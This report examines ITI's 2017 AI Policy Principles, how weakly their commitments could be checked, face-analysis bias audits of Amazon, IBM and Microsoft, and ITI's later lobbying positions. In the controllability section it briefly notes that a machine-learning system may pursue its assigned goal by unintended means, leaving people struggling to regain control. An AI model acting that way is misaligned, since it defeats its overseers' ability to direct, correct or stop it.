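# The Information Technology Industry Council's 2017 AI Policy Principles and industry self-governance

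## What are the AI Policy Principles, and why did a trade association publish them in 2017?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association for technology companies, published the five-page AI Policy Principles on 24 October 2017. The document set out what the industry would do to make artificial intelligence safe and fair, what ITI wanted from governments, and what it thought industry and governments should do together. The United States then had no federal agency dedicated to regulating AI, Gizmodo Australia reported.

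Companies in one industry fund a trade association to represent their shared interests, usually to governments. ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as the National Association of Office Appliance Manufacturers and took its present name in 1994. By 2017 its members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Axios article *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* also listed IBM. ITI's president told a House subcommittee twelve days before ITI released the principles that it was the "premier advocacy and policy organization" for the world's leading innovation companies (*Testimony of Dean Garfield*, 2017). Its mandate, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, was to encourage governments everywhere to adopt policies that "promote innovation and growth for the tech industry." This is a mandate to lobby, and it gives ITI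 no role in supervising the companies that fund it.

### What a trade association can require of its members

Membership in American trade associations is voluntary. Member companies pay dues and supply the executives who sit on the board. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, associations worry constantly about keeping members because dues fund their budgets. A company that dislikes a new obligation can quit and still benefit from much of the association's lobbying, since a favourable law applies to members and non-members alike. Associations therefore have good reason to ask little of their members. Of the thousands that operate nationally in the United States, Nash counted only about seven with codes of environmental management practice.

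An association can still make a code a condition of membership. The Chemical Manufacturers Association did so in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme created as public confidence in the industry was collapsing, partly because of the 1984 chemical release in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, and each member assessed its own progress once a year. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Gentle pressure had some effect,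 though perhaps not the intended one, since Nash reports that some firms apparently resigned rather than improve.

Competition law also limits self-governance, because many of an association's members are rivals and US antitrust enforcers treat its rules as joint decisions by competitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against an association of music teachers whose code of ethics stopped members from soliciting one another's students, and the association agreed to change the code. Rules with a legitimate purpose carry less legal risk. The FTC (2015) let a skating association keep a narrow version of a similar ban for situations where skaters' safety might justify it, and its general guidance allows associations to help establish standards that protect the public. ITI could therefore probably have required its members to test their systems for bias, for example. Punishing a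 member that refused would have been harder, because antitrust rules, as King and Lenox note, often restrict the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

Self-regulation means that an industry sets its own rules and, if they are enforced at all, enforces them itself. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), similarly defines it as an arrangement in which firms "agree to act in prescribed ways" under rules or principles of their own making. This definition is broad enough to include a bare statement of principles. But according to the OECD, a scheme's success depends on how strong the commitments are, how much of the industry they cover, how far firms keep to them, and what happens to firms that don't.

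Nash offers a more graduated test, which ranks codes by how reliably they lead to action. Under the weakest codes, members only declare a commitment. Under stronger ones, they adopt policies, set targets, submit to audits and finally publish their results. The nuclear power industry has gone further. By the time King and Lenox wrote, its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had twice disclosed its own assessment to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. ITI attached no audit, reporting duty or penalty to the AI Policy Principles, so they rank at the lowest level of Nash's test.

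### The document and its release

ITI's member companies worked on the text for about a year, according to Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017). IBM, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and NCR, which makes cash machines and checkout systems, provided supporting statements for the release, Nextgov reported in *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2017). In his own statement, Garfield described the Principles as a way to "formalize our promise to responsible design of AI" and as a "compass" that would evolve along with the technology. He left open whether members had made a commitment they could break or had only accepted a general direction.

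The introduction, reproduced in beSpacific's *Information Technology Industry Council*, defines AI broadly as a suite of technologies that can learn, reason, adapt and perform tasks "in ways inspired by the human mind." This definition covers both a photo-sorting app and a system that recommends criminal sentences. Three parts follow the introduction, and 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T* includes their titles and headings in its summary.

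| Part | Topics under its headings |
|---|---|
| Industry's responsibility in promoting responsible development and use | How companies design and release AI; safety and controllability; the quality of the data; interpretability; who is liable when a system acts autonomously |
| The opportunity for governments to invest in and enable the AI ecosystem | Research funding; flexibility in regulation; innovation and internet security; privacy and cybersecurity; international standards and good practice |
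| The opportunity for public-private partnerships | Democratizing access and creating equality of opportunity; science and technology education; workforce; public-private partnership |

Controllability is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system, and interpretability is how well people can understand why a system gave a particular output. The first part also commits the industry to "ethics by design", which means considering foreseeable harm and misuse while building a system instead of after releasing it. A public-private partnership is a project that government and companies, often with universities, fund or run together. ITI wanted more of these partnerships for research, education and retraining.

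Only the first of the three parts is about the industry's own conduct. The second has just as many headings and consists of requests to governments, mainly for research funding and caution about new laws. Thompson, in *Regulating the Robots*, a short Georgetown law review note from November 2017, described the document as a playbook for both industry and government, which seems fair.

At least some of the requests in the Principles were already ITI policy. In his October testimony, which was about digital trade rather than AI, Garfield had asked for international rules against forced transfers of technology, source code, algorithms and encryption. The Principles include almost the same list among the things governments should not demand from companies as a condition of doing business.

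### The economic forecasts

ITI made a largely economic case for AI to policymakers. It cited projections that AI would create more than $60 billion of value a year in the United States by 2020, and between $7 trillion and $13 trillion worldwide by 2025. 9to5Mac put the $13 trillion figure in its headline, while Gizmodo Australia wrote of at least $7 trillion.

The low and high estimates differ by $6 trillion, which suggests that the projections were rough. Even the lower worldwide figure is more than a hundred times the American one, though it is for only five years later. The two figures therefore probably measure different things, perhaps sales of AI products in one case and gains across the whole economy in the other. A policy paper by Intel (2017) from the same month cited a bank's estimate that the global market for AI and robotics would reach $153 billion by 2020, which is similar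 in scale to ITI's American figure and far below its worldwide one.

ITI used such numbers routinely. Garfield's testimony that month included a McKinsey estimate that international data flows, worth $2.8 trillion to the world economy in 2014, could be worth $11 trillion by 2025. Both times, ITI used the forecast to argue that because the technology would bring such large gains, a law that slowed it down would be very expensive. That argument also assumes that regulation would slow AI down and that the harm it prevented would be worth less than the lost growth, and a forecast of AI's total value is not evidence for either assumption.

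### Why 2017

Garfield told Axios that the industry had learned painful lessons by staying out of past debates about technology and social change. He said its instinct was to concentrate on building things, but companies now recognised that "our ability to innovate is going to be affected by how society perceives it." He also promised in The Hill that human safety would be "at the center" of how companies deployed AI, a remark that ExecutiveBiz's *Tech Trade Group Issues Policy Principles to Promote Responsible AI R&D, Deployment* repeated.

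Axios said more bluntly that the companies hoped a pledge to handle their power responsibly would win points with critics in Washington, and that showing they could police themselves would help stave off regulation. This is compatible with what Garfield said, since a loss of public trust is a common cause of regulation. It also fits the history of other industries. Nash found that the chemical, oil and forestry associations adopted their codes when public opinion had turned against them, and suggests that such codes serve mainly to deflect regulation. The OECD lists pre-empting formal regulation among the benefits of self-regulation to industry. This motive is common, and it doesn't show whether a given code is any good.

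ITI's members don't fit Nash's pattern in one respect. Codes tended to appear in industries that sell to other firms, where the public sees the risks but not the product, and where one company's accident damages the reputation of the others. Drug companies had felt no need for a code, because patients experience the benefits of medicine themselves. Apple, Google and Facebook were household names with enormous numbers of users, so on this account a collective code should have been less urgent for them.

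By October 2017, however, familiarity no longer offered much protection. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral on 10 October described Google, Facebook and Twitter scrambling to respond to revelations that Russian-linked accounts had used their services to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. Facebook had reported record lobbying spending of more than $3.2 million in the first quarter of the year, and Google a record of almost $6 million in the second. Congressional committees had summoned executives from all three companies to testify on 1 November, eight days after ITI's release. AI was also drawing criticism. Gizmodo Australia mentioned biased systems, fears about jobs, and Elon Musk's warning that governments should regulate "before it's too late."

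The election scandal explains the mood in which the Principles appeared better than it explains why ITI wrote them. If the drafting took about a year, it began around the autumn of 2016, long before Google's disclosures about Russian advertising. Other groups had started to write principles and codes for AI by that autumn.

### The other statements of 2016 and 2017

The Partnership on AI came first. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it in September 2016 as a non-profit to develop best practices for the industry. Criticism began before the group was named, when mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016) objected that outsiders could not see how these companies thought about benefit and harm. The Asilomar principles followed in 2017, from the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) discussed the conference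 with a philosopher who had attended. In September 2017 the Software and Information Industry Association, another Washington trade group, issued ethical principles for AI and data analytics. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, set up a research group, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in early October. Intel published a policy paper the week before ITI's Principles appeared, with recommendations on research funding, jobs, access to data, privacy and accountability.

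Many of ITI's members already belonged to the Partnership on AI, as Associations Now observed, so they already had somewhere to discuss good practice. As a trade association, ITI offered them a common position to present to lawmakers, with the industry's promises and requests in the same document.

Clarke (2019) regards the principles published from 2016 to 2019 as a concerted effort to calm a public alarmed by the industry's own ambitious claims. "Concerted" may be too strong, because the statements came from bodies with quite different aims, and even Intel and ITI differed substantively on accountability. Intel wrote that oversight by regulators "will be essential for society to trust AI", and it endorsed a set of accountability principles that includes external verification and external enforcement. A week later ITI, with Intel among its members, committed only to helping find a "reasonable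 accountability framework." The OECD warns that industry codes may have to be watered down to win enough support, which seems likely for a text that dozens of competing companies must all accept.

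## What did the industry promise, and could anyone check it?

ITI made five commitments on the industry's behalf, in about 400 words. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reprints them in full. A commitment is easy to check if it specifies who must act, what they must do, by when, and how an outsider could tell that they hadn't.

| Commitment | Who must act | What they must do | By when | How an outsider could detect a failure |
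|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible design and deployment | "We", the industry | Build unnamed principles into design; take steps against predictable misuse | No date | Only after harm, by arguing that the company should have foreseen it |
| Safety and controllability | "Technologists", and AI systems themselves | Design safely; build in safeguards for human control | During development, by implication | Perhaps after an accident; ITI set no measure of control |
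| Robust and representative data | "Industry" | Understand the data; test for bias | Before and throughout deployment | By testing the product, though this would not reveal whether the company had tested it |
| Interpretability | "We" | Work with others to reduce bias and other harms | No date | Hardly at all; almost any joint project would count |
| Liability due to autonomy | "We" | Help to inform an accountability framework | No date | Hardly at all; almost any contribution to the debate would count |

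Press coverage made the first column sound firmer than it was. Axios reported in its headline that tech companies were pledging to use AI responsibly, and Digital Watch's *Tech industry groups adopts AI policy principles* listed what "the companies commit to". But ITI named no company in the five commitments, and no executive who would be accountable for a failure.

### Predictable misuse

In its commitment on design, ITI accepted a responsibility to "integrate principles into the design of AI technologies, beyond compliance with existing laws." It didn't say which principles, so nobody can measure how far beyond the law a company has gone. ITI also wanted highly autonomous systems to respect international conventions on human dignity, rights and freedoms. It didn't name the conventions, and since human rights treaties mostly bind states, a company would have to work out for itself what compliance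 meant.

The most concrete pledge is to take steps to avoid the "reasonably predictable misuse" of AI. Software that works as intended can still do harm when customers find other uses for it. A program that groups holiday photographs by face could help someone identify protesters in a crowd. No developer can foresee every such use, so it seems fair to hold a company responsible only for those it could reasonably have expected.

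Deciding which misuses were predictable is difficult. After an accident or a scandal, almost any misuse looks predictable, while a company planning a launch can tell itself that the same misuse is unlikely. A court could examine internal warnings and earlier incidents and then rule, but ITI appointed nobody to make that judgment. It also promised only "steps", so a company could keep the promise by putting a warning in the product manual.

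A rule can use words like "reasonably" and still be checkable, and European lawmakers later used very similar ones. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require providers of those systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. It also relies on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications, and presumes that a company following them has complied. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that even with these provisions, companies and regulators will need further guidance. ITI's phrase was not backed by a legal duty, a definition of who was responsible, or technical standards.

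### Keeping systems under human control

ITI used its firmest language on safety. It wrote that the development of autonomous systems "must have safeguards to ensure controllability of the AI system by humans", adapted to the context in which each system operates. It was less clear about who was responsible for this. It gave technologists a responsibility for safe design, but also wrote that autonomous agents "must treat the safety of users and third parties as a paramount concern", though software can't make a promise or be held responsible for breaking one. Two months later UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, addressed this in its own principles, which Clarke also reprints. They said that legal responsibility for a robot should lie with a person.

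The engineering problem begins with the difference between automation and autonomy. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) describes cruise control as automated because it regulates a car's speed while the driver stays in active control. An autonomous car makes decisions without the driver. The article's example is the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while driving itself in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver behind the wheel could in principle have stopped the car.

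Researchers at the University of York explain why having a person present isn't enough. People need time, knowledge and skill to override a system. If they lack any of these, the developer needs to be confident enough that the system is safe before anyone switches it on. The researchers add that when operators depend on the system to know what is happening, its reliability matters more than their ability to intervene. Thompson raised another difficulty a month after ITI published the Principles. A machine learning system may pursue the goal its programmers gave it by means they never intended, and people may then struggle to regain control.

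ITI could therefore have meant anything from an off switch to continuous supervision. The AI Standards Hub, a British body that tracks standards work, describes automated systems ranging from those under direct external control to those under none, and notes that needs differ by domain. This supports ITI's decision to leave the details to context. But ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, shows that controllability can be specified in terms engineers can test. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how the system moves between states, and how control passes to a person and at what cost. An inspector who had this information about a particular product could judge whether its safeguards were adequate, but ITI's wording includes no measurable criteria for doing so.

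### Testing data for bias

The data commitment comes closest to passing the four-question test. ITI wrote that industry had a responsibility "to test for potential bias before and throughout the deployment of AI systems," which specifies both an activity and its timing. Such testing matters because a machine-learning system learns from examples and usually performs worst on the kinds of people who rarely appear in them. Developers can easily miss the failure if the same people are also rare in the test data. In some face-image collections that researchers commonly used at the time, women made up as little as 22.5% of the faces and darker-skinned people as little as 5.4%.

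ITI didn't say what a company should do with the results of its tests. A company that found a severe bias, told nobody and released the product anyway would have kept this part of the commitment. ITI also didn't say how large a difference between groups was acceptable.

ITI called for both the responsible use of data and larger, more representative datasets, but the second aim can work against the first. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that even well-intentioned audits of face-processing systems can harm the groups they are meant to protect, because the data is so sensitive. IBM ran into a related problem when it tried to correct bias in its own products by building a more diverse set of face images from Flickr photographs. Flickr users had shared the photographs under open licences without knowing they would end up in a face-recognition dataset.

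### Interpretability and liability

Many AI systems produce their outputs through millions of calculations that don't correspond to any rule a person could read, so someone refused a loan, or a judge looking at a risk score, may be unable to find out how the system reached its result. Under the heading "Interpretability", ITI promised to work with government, academia and others on reducing bias and inequity in automated decisions. It predicted only that tools for interpretability "will play an important role" in many contexts, so a company could release a completely opaque system without breaking this commitment.

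Other groups asked for more transparency in 2017. The Internet Society, a non-profit, wrote in April that people should be able to understand an AI system's decisions, especially those that affect public safety or lead to discrimination. In December the engineers' association IEEE called for standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency."

ITI identified a real legal problem with liability. If a clerk wrongly stops someone's benefits, the victim can blame the clerk or the agency. If a system makes the decision, the fault could lie with the company that built it, the supplier of the data, the agency that bought it or the official who relied on it. Each can blame the others, and the system may have changed since its maker delivered it. The victim may be unable to get compensation from anyone.

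ITI proposed to partner with others "to inform a reasonable accountability framework for all entities." By offering to "inform" the framework, ITI was offering to contribute to something that somebody else would decide. It also did not say what it meant by accountability, which can mean being able to trace how a decision came about, having to justify it, or having to pay for the damage. These have very different costs for a company.

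Other groups had already proposed actual rules. In November 2016, the digital working group of the Greens/European Free Alliance, a group in the European Parliament, wanted producers to be responsible for safety regardless of their user agreements. It also suggested considering compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even when it is not at fault. In January 2017, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, said institutions should be responsible for the algorithms they use, even when they can't explain the results in detail.

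ITI had an obvious reason to avoid this choice. Its members included chipmakers, cloud providers, software developers and manufacturers of finished machines, and any specific rule would have moved costs from some of them to others. They could all accept the word "reasonable" because it didn't specify who would pay.

### How much can general wording excuse?

The principles' general wording is defensible. The same text had to cover cash machines, search engines and self-driving cars, and a safeguard that suits one may be useless for another. The technology was also changing fast, so a detailed rule from 2017 might have become outdated. ITI backed voluntary, consensus-based standards, as Inside Privacy noted, so engineers could fill in the details later. Something like this happened with controllability, though the ISO/IEC specification arrived seven years later and did not come from ITI.

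This argument explains why ITI set no error limits or response times, but not why it left out procedures, which need not depend on the product. ITI did not require members to name a responsible officer, publish a yearly account of their bias tests, or let an independent auditor check a sample. A maker of cash machines and a search company could both have done these things by a fixed date, and ITI could have listed the members that didn't.

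The ACM showed that more specific wording was possible. Nine months before ITI published its principles, the ACM urged institutions to record their models, data and decisions so that auditors could examine them if someone suspected harm. It also called for routine tests for discrimination and encouraged institutions to publish the results. However, its members were individual computing professionals, and it is easier to recommend duties mostly for other people's companies than to accept them oneself.

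Clarke counted how many of 50 principles for responsible AI each document reflected at least modestly, and gave ITI 6, the ACM 5 and Google's 2018 principles 7. These scores measure breadth, so they are a poor guide to how easily an outsider could check each document's principles. The ACM scored below ITI, although its recommendations were far easier to check.

### A test case from 2018

An audit of face-analysis software shows how the data commitment would work in a dispute. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested how well products from five companies classified faces as male or female. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were ITI members. The other two were Kairos, a small private firm, and Megvii, the Chinese developer of Face++.

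The audit followed up on Gender Shades, an earlier audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in May 2017. They sent the companies their findings that December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether this publicity had led the companies to improve their products.

The researchers used the same test images, a set of portraits of members of parliament called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Women made up 44.6% of the set and darker-skinned people 46.4%, according to a dermatologist's classification of skin types. On 21 August 2018 the researchers sent the portraits to each service as an ordinary software developer would, so they didn't need any company's permission or source code. This kind of outside testing mattered because ITI opposed government demands for source code.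 They then calculated each group's error rate, leaving out photographs in which the software found no face.

| Product | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
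| Amazon | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

In 2018 every product made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. For IBM the figures were 16.97% and about 0.3%.

Amazon's overall error rate of 8.66% obscures its much higher rate for darker-skinned women, 31.37%. If women were about equally common among the darker- and lighter-skinned people in the test set, darker-skinned women made up roughly a fifth of it (0.446 × 0.464 ≈ 0.207) and accounted for about 6.5 of the 8.66 percentage points (0.207 × 31.37), or three quarters of Amazon's errors. A company could therefore test its product honestly and report 91% accuracy without noticing this disparity.

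All three companies from the first audit had released new versions within seven months of receiving its findings. The timing doesn't prove that the audit caused the improvement, since nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 for comparison. There is even less reason to credit the Principles, because Amazon, IBM and Microsoft all belonged to the association that made the data commitment, yet their products performed very differently.

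Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the findings misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that facial analysis, which estimates features such as gender, is a different technology from facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He also said the researchers had tested a version that Amazon replaced in November 2018 and hadn't stated their confidence threshold, the score below which a customer chooses to discard the software's answers. Amazon said it tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It also said it could not reproduce the researchers' results.

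ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, supported Amazon's distinction between analysis and recognition, complaining in *Note to Press* (2019) that almost all the news coverage had confused the two. About two dozen AI researchers disagreed in an open letter that April. They considered the technologies closely related and thought that bias in one was a reason to worry about the other, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 recognition algorithms could confirm that two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. This makes the researchers' worry reasonable for the industry in general, but it doesn't show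 how well Amazon's own recognition system worked.

The confidence threshold matters a good deal. When IBM repeated the test on its own product, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. Customers may not be that strict. Amazon told police to use a 99% threshold for facial recognition, but a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition said it set no threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini also pointed out that customers may keep using old versions, and that Amazon had published too little about its test images for anyone to judge its result.

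The researchers have the better case on the narrow question, because their figures describe a product that Amazon was selling in August 2018, and a company test of a later version can't refute them. But Amazon was right that the figures don't measure how often police would match the wrong person.

The data commitment could not have settled any of this. Amazon had tested for bias, as ITI promised, but its critics had also tested and got opposite results. Deciding between them would have required rules on which task and version to test, which threshold to apply, how to group people and what to publish. ITI supplied no such rules, and neither did US law. Nobody had to publish performance figures for the facial recognition systems that American police used, as Buolamwini (2019) told a House committee that May in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*.

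In June 2020, during widespread protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial recognition market and shut down the service the researchers had tested. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

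## What did the Principles ask of governments, and how has ITI's position changed?

In the second part of the Principles, ITI asked governments to pay for research and to be slow to regulate. It wanted them to keep offering funding and incentives for "long-term, high-risk" work in fields such as robotics, human augmentation and data analytics, according to Inside Privacy. The usual economic argument for this is that companies left to themselves do too little research that may take twenty years or fail, because they can't count on profiting from it. ITI's members would benefit from this taxpayer funding, as would universities.

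Gizmodo Australia objected that these companies hardly needed public money and that ITI's principles did not include funding AI safety. The second objection was stronger, and a year later ITI asked the federal government to invest in research on the accountability, safety, fairness and privacy of AI systems.

ITI encouraged governments to look at their existing tools and "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might "inadvertently or unnecessarily" hold back responsible AI. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new law, even though the wording objects only to unnecessary obstacles. Where governments did need to act, ITI preferred rules for particular sectors. In the passage that 9to5Mac reproduced, it reasoned that "one regulatory approach will not fit all AI applications".

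ITI also wanted governments to protect intellectual property by every available means, including trade agreements, and to support voluntary global standards, which spare companies from redesigning their products for each country. It discouraged governments from requiring companies to provide access to technology, source code, algorithms or encryption keys, as MacRumors reported in *Industry Group Representing Apple and Google Releases AI Policy Principles* (2017).

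### Who would pay for the partnerships?

In the third part, ITI proposed that companies, universities and governments work together to give more people access to computing resources, education and training, teach more science and technology in schools, and help workers whose jobs AI changes or eliminates. Its reason was that existing gaps in wages, income and wealth could grow if AI's value "favors only certain incumbent entities", a slightly surprising argument from a group with so many dominant companies in it.

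ITI predicted that partnerships would make AI "an attractive investment for both government and private industry". This implies that both would contribute, but ITI proposed no amounts and no way to divide the cost. The intended beneficiaries were students, displaced workers and developers without much computing power. Companies would also benefit because they could hire the newly trained workers, and the cloud providers among ITI's members sell the computing time that a government might buy for others. ITI accepted a general responsibility for "helping to train the workforce of the future", but did not suggest that a company should pay to retrain workers displaced by its product.

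By 2026 ITI could cite some actual company spending on training. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, told the Senate Banking Committee that the chipmaker TSMC was putting more than $5 million into an apprenticeship programme, and that OpenAI, Google, Intel and Microsoft were working with community colleges. The apprenticeship money is about 0.003% of the $165 billion TSMC had announced it would invest in the United States, although it may not be all the company spends on training. Flynn asked for federal funding of science and computing education to match the companies' efforts.

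Flynn was also more optimistic about jobs than ITI had been in 2017, when the Principles acknowledged possible job losses and displacement. He testified that current evidence showed AI "shifting and creating jobs, not replacing them", though he also backed three bills to study its effects on work.

### The argument for restraint

ITI argued for caution on the grounds that applications of AI vary widely and that too much regulation reduces the number of products brought to market, "particularly by startups and smaller businesses".

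Applications do vary, but this is an argument about how to write rules, not whether to write them. The argument works best where a competent regulator already exists, as with cars or medical devices, and less well for software that no agency clearly supervises. General-purpose models are harder still, because the same model may draft letters in a hospital, screen loan applications in a bank and find security holes for a hacker. Sector regulators can each examine one use, but none is responsible for the decisions a developer makes while training the model, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

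The claim about small firms rests on fixed costs. Suppose an annual audit costs $200,000 whatever the size of the company. That is 10% of revenue for a startup earning $2 million, and 0.0002% for a company earning $100 billion. A badly designed law could therefore protect the incumbents it was meant to restrain. Legislators can easily avoid this by exempting small companies, and the main federal proposal of 2026 would apply its safety duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The drawback is that revenue measures whether a company can afford an audit but is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Still, ITI's members were mostly above any such threshold, so the cost to startups was a weak reason for sparing them.

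A better argument for restraint in 2017 was that nobody quite knew what to require. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who worried about AI's dangers, told Gizmodo Australia that regulation would be necessary eventually but needed more research first. He said people calling for rules were struggling to explain what the rules should cover and how to enforce them. This justified some delay, but the argument becomes less persuasive each year, especially if companies don't use the time to publish evidence regulators could learn from.

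### Can regulators hold a company to account without seeing its code?

ITI argued that failing to protect source code and proprietary algorithms "could present a significant cyber risk". Other business groups also called for this protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in its AI principles that governments must not require companies to transfer or provide access to source code, algorithms or data sets.

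Unlike a statement of principles, a trade agreement would make such a request legally binding on governments. Irion (2022) examined how clauses on software source code in digital trade law can limit domestic rules that require access to it. Digital rights advocates worry that these clauses will make it harder to hold the providers of algorithmic systems accountable across borders. A treaty can still restrict a parliament that decides years later that it wants independent inspection.

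If a bank's software seems to refuse loans unfairly to applicants from one ethnic group, an outsider could submit a thousand pairs of applications that are identical except for details suggesting the applicant's ethnicity, and count how often the decisions differ. The 2018 audit of face-analysis products showed that this kind of test doesn't require source code.

But outside testing can't establish whether the bank already knew about the problem, or which training data caused it. The bank might also replace the software before the test finishes. And many important systems aren't open to the public. Nobody can send a thousand invented defendants to a court's risk-scoring tool unless the court or the supplier cooperates.

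An inspector would also often learn little from source code alone. The code of a machine-learning system mostly describes how the system learns, while its behaviour depends on the numerical settings it acquired from data. The inspector would usually learn more by running the system, examining records of the training data and reading the company's internal test results. So a regulator can often do without the source code, but it still needs some form of access. ITI's list included "technology" and "algorithms" as well as code, and a company could cite those words to oppose nearly any inspection.

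ITI's position can also be read more narrowly, since it objected to such demands as a condition of doing business. A foreign government that demands a company's code before letting it sell anything may pass the code to a local competitor. A court order to disclose code after an accident is quite different, and ITI did not clearly oppose such orders.

Industry's best reply is that every extra copy of valuable code could be stolen. TechNet, another technology trade group, does not reject audits but wants any requirement to balance trade secrets and technical feasibility. Confidential audits would meet much of this concern. Inspectors could work on the company's premises under a legal duty of secrecy and publish only their conclusions. They would need to be independent, since an auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it.

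ITI had a strong case on encryption keys, because a key can open customers' private data and is of no use to an inspector looking for bias. Routine handovers of source code would also create risks for fairly little benefit. But neither point justifies refusing a confidential inspection of a system that may have harmed people.

### Voluntary standards and existing laws, 2018 to 2025

ITI restated its position in October 2018, when the federal government asked for advice on its plan for AI research. ITI (2018) cited the Principles as its promise of responsible design and repeated the clause on caution almost word for word. It also asked for regular meetings with officials, perhaps quarterly, and free access to government datasets in a form suitable for machine learning.

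ITI was more specific about enforcement than before. It asked governments to limit mandatory requirements, apparently to matters such as public safety, and otherwise to rely on "voluntary implementation and self-attestation". Under self-attestation, a company declares that it meets a standard, and nobody else has to check. In an appendix, however, ITI wrote that standards should not replace the development or updating of national laws on AI. This concession left room for legislation even where industry had written a good standard.

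The same document contains an early version of ITI's later argument about the states. California had passed a consumer privacy law, and ITI warned that more state laws would worsen the existing "patchwork" and could have a chilling effect on AI. ITI recommended a national privacy law but did not yet ask Congress to override state laws on AI itself.

ITI's 2021 global policy recommendations were more favourable to regulation. According to NIGP (2023), an association for public purchasing officials, they encouraged governments to regulate AI to address specific harms, with common parameters and a risk-based approach. Companies' responsibilities included responsible design, cybersecurity, privacy protection and ethical use of data. NIGP's summary does not name a regulator or mention state laws.

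By 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a subject of congressional hearings. Strayer (2023), ITI's executive vice president of policy, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* that new legislation made sense only where existing law was insufficient or absent. He said consumer protection law already covered deceptive uses of AI, product liability law covered physical injuries, civil rights law covered employment discrimination, and copyright law covered disputes about training data. Existing agencies and courts would enforce these laws.

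This is a sensible way to avoid duplicating laws, but most of the laws on Strayer's list apply after someone has been hurt. The victim, or an agency acting for them, must discover that AI played a part and prove it caused the harm. ITI recognised in 2017 that autonomous systems could make it hard to decide who was liable.

Strayer did accept that companies should have a duty to tell people when AI plays a significant role in a decision or interacts with them directly, and to explain in plain language broadly how it works and what its known limits are. He assigned this duty to the deployer, the company that uses the system, which is often a customer of ITI's members. He also supported building the AI Risk Management Framework into federal contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had written the framework as voluntary guidance, so ITI was suggesting a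 practical way to make it binding on government suppliers.

Strayer wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law that would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. But he objected to a privacy bill that also required companies to evaluate their algorithms and assess their impact. He called those requirements premature and too broad, and wanted Congress to keep AI rules separate.

ITI later published an AI Accountability Framework for high-risk uses of AI. It assigned tasks to developers and deployers, and it covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to MeriTalk, it also introduced "auditability", meaning that an organisation keeps documentation of its risk assessments. Good records would make an audit much easier, but keeping them doesn't oblige a company to allow one. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, went further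 and recommended that federal policy not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that it require some accountability measures in proportion to risk.

ITI supported government testing more strongly than government penalties. In October 2024 it joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, and others in a letter asking Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute permanently in law. They argued that the country otherwise risked letting others write the rules (ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). The institute was part of NIST, which develops standards and measurements and does not punish companies. A year later ITI asked the White House to modernise outdated policies and create a unified federal framework for AI (Smith, 2025, *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*).

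### The Great American AI Act

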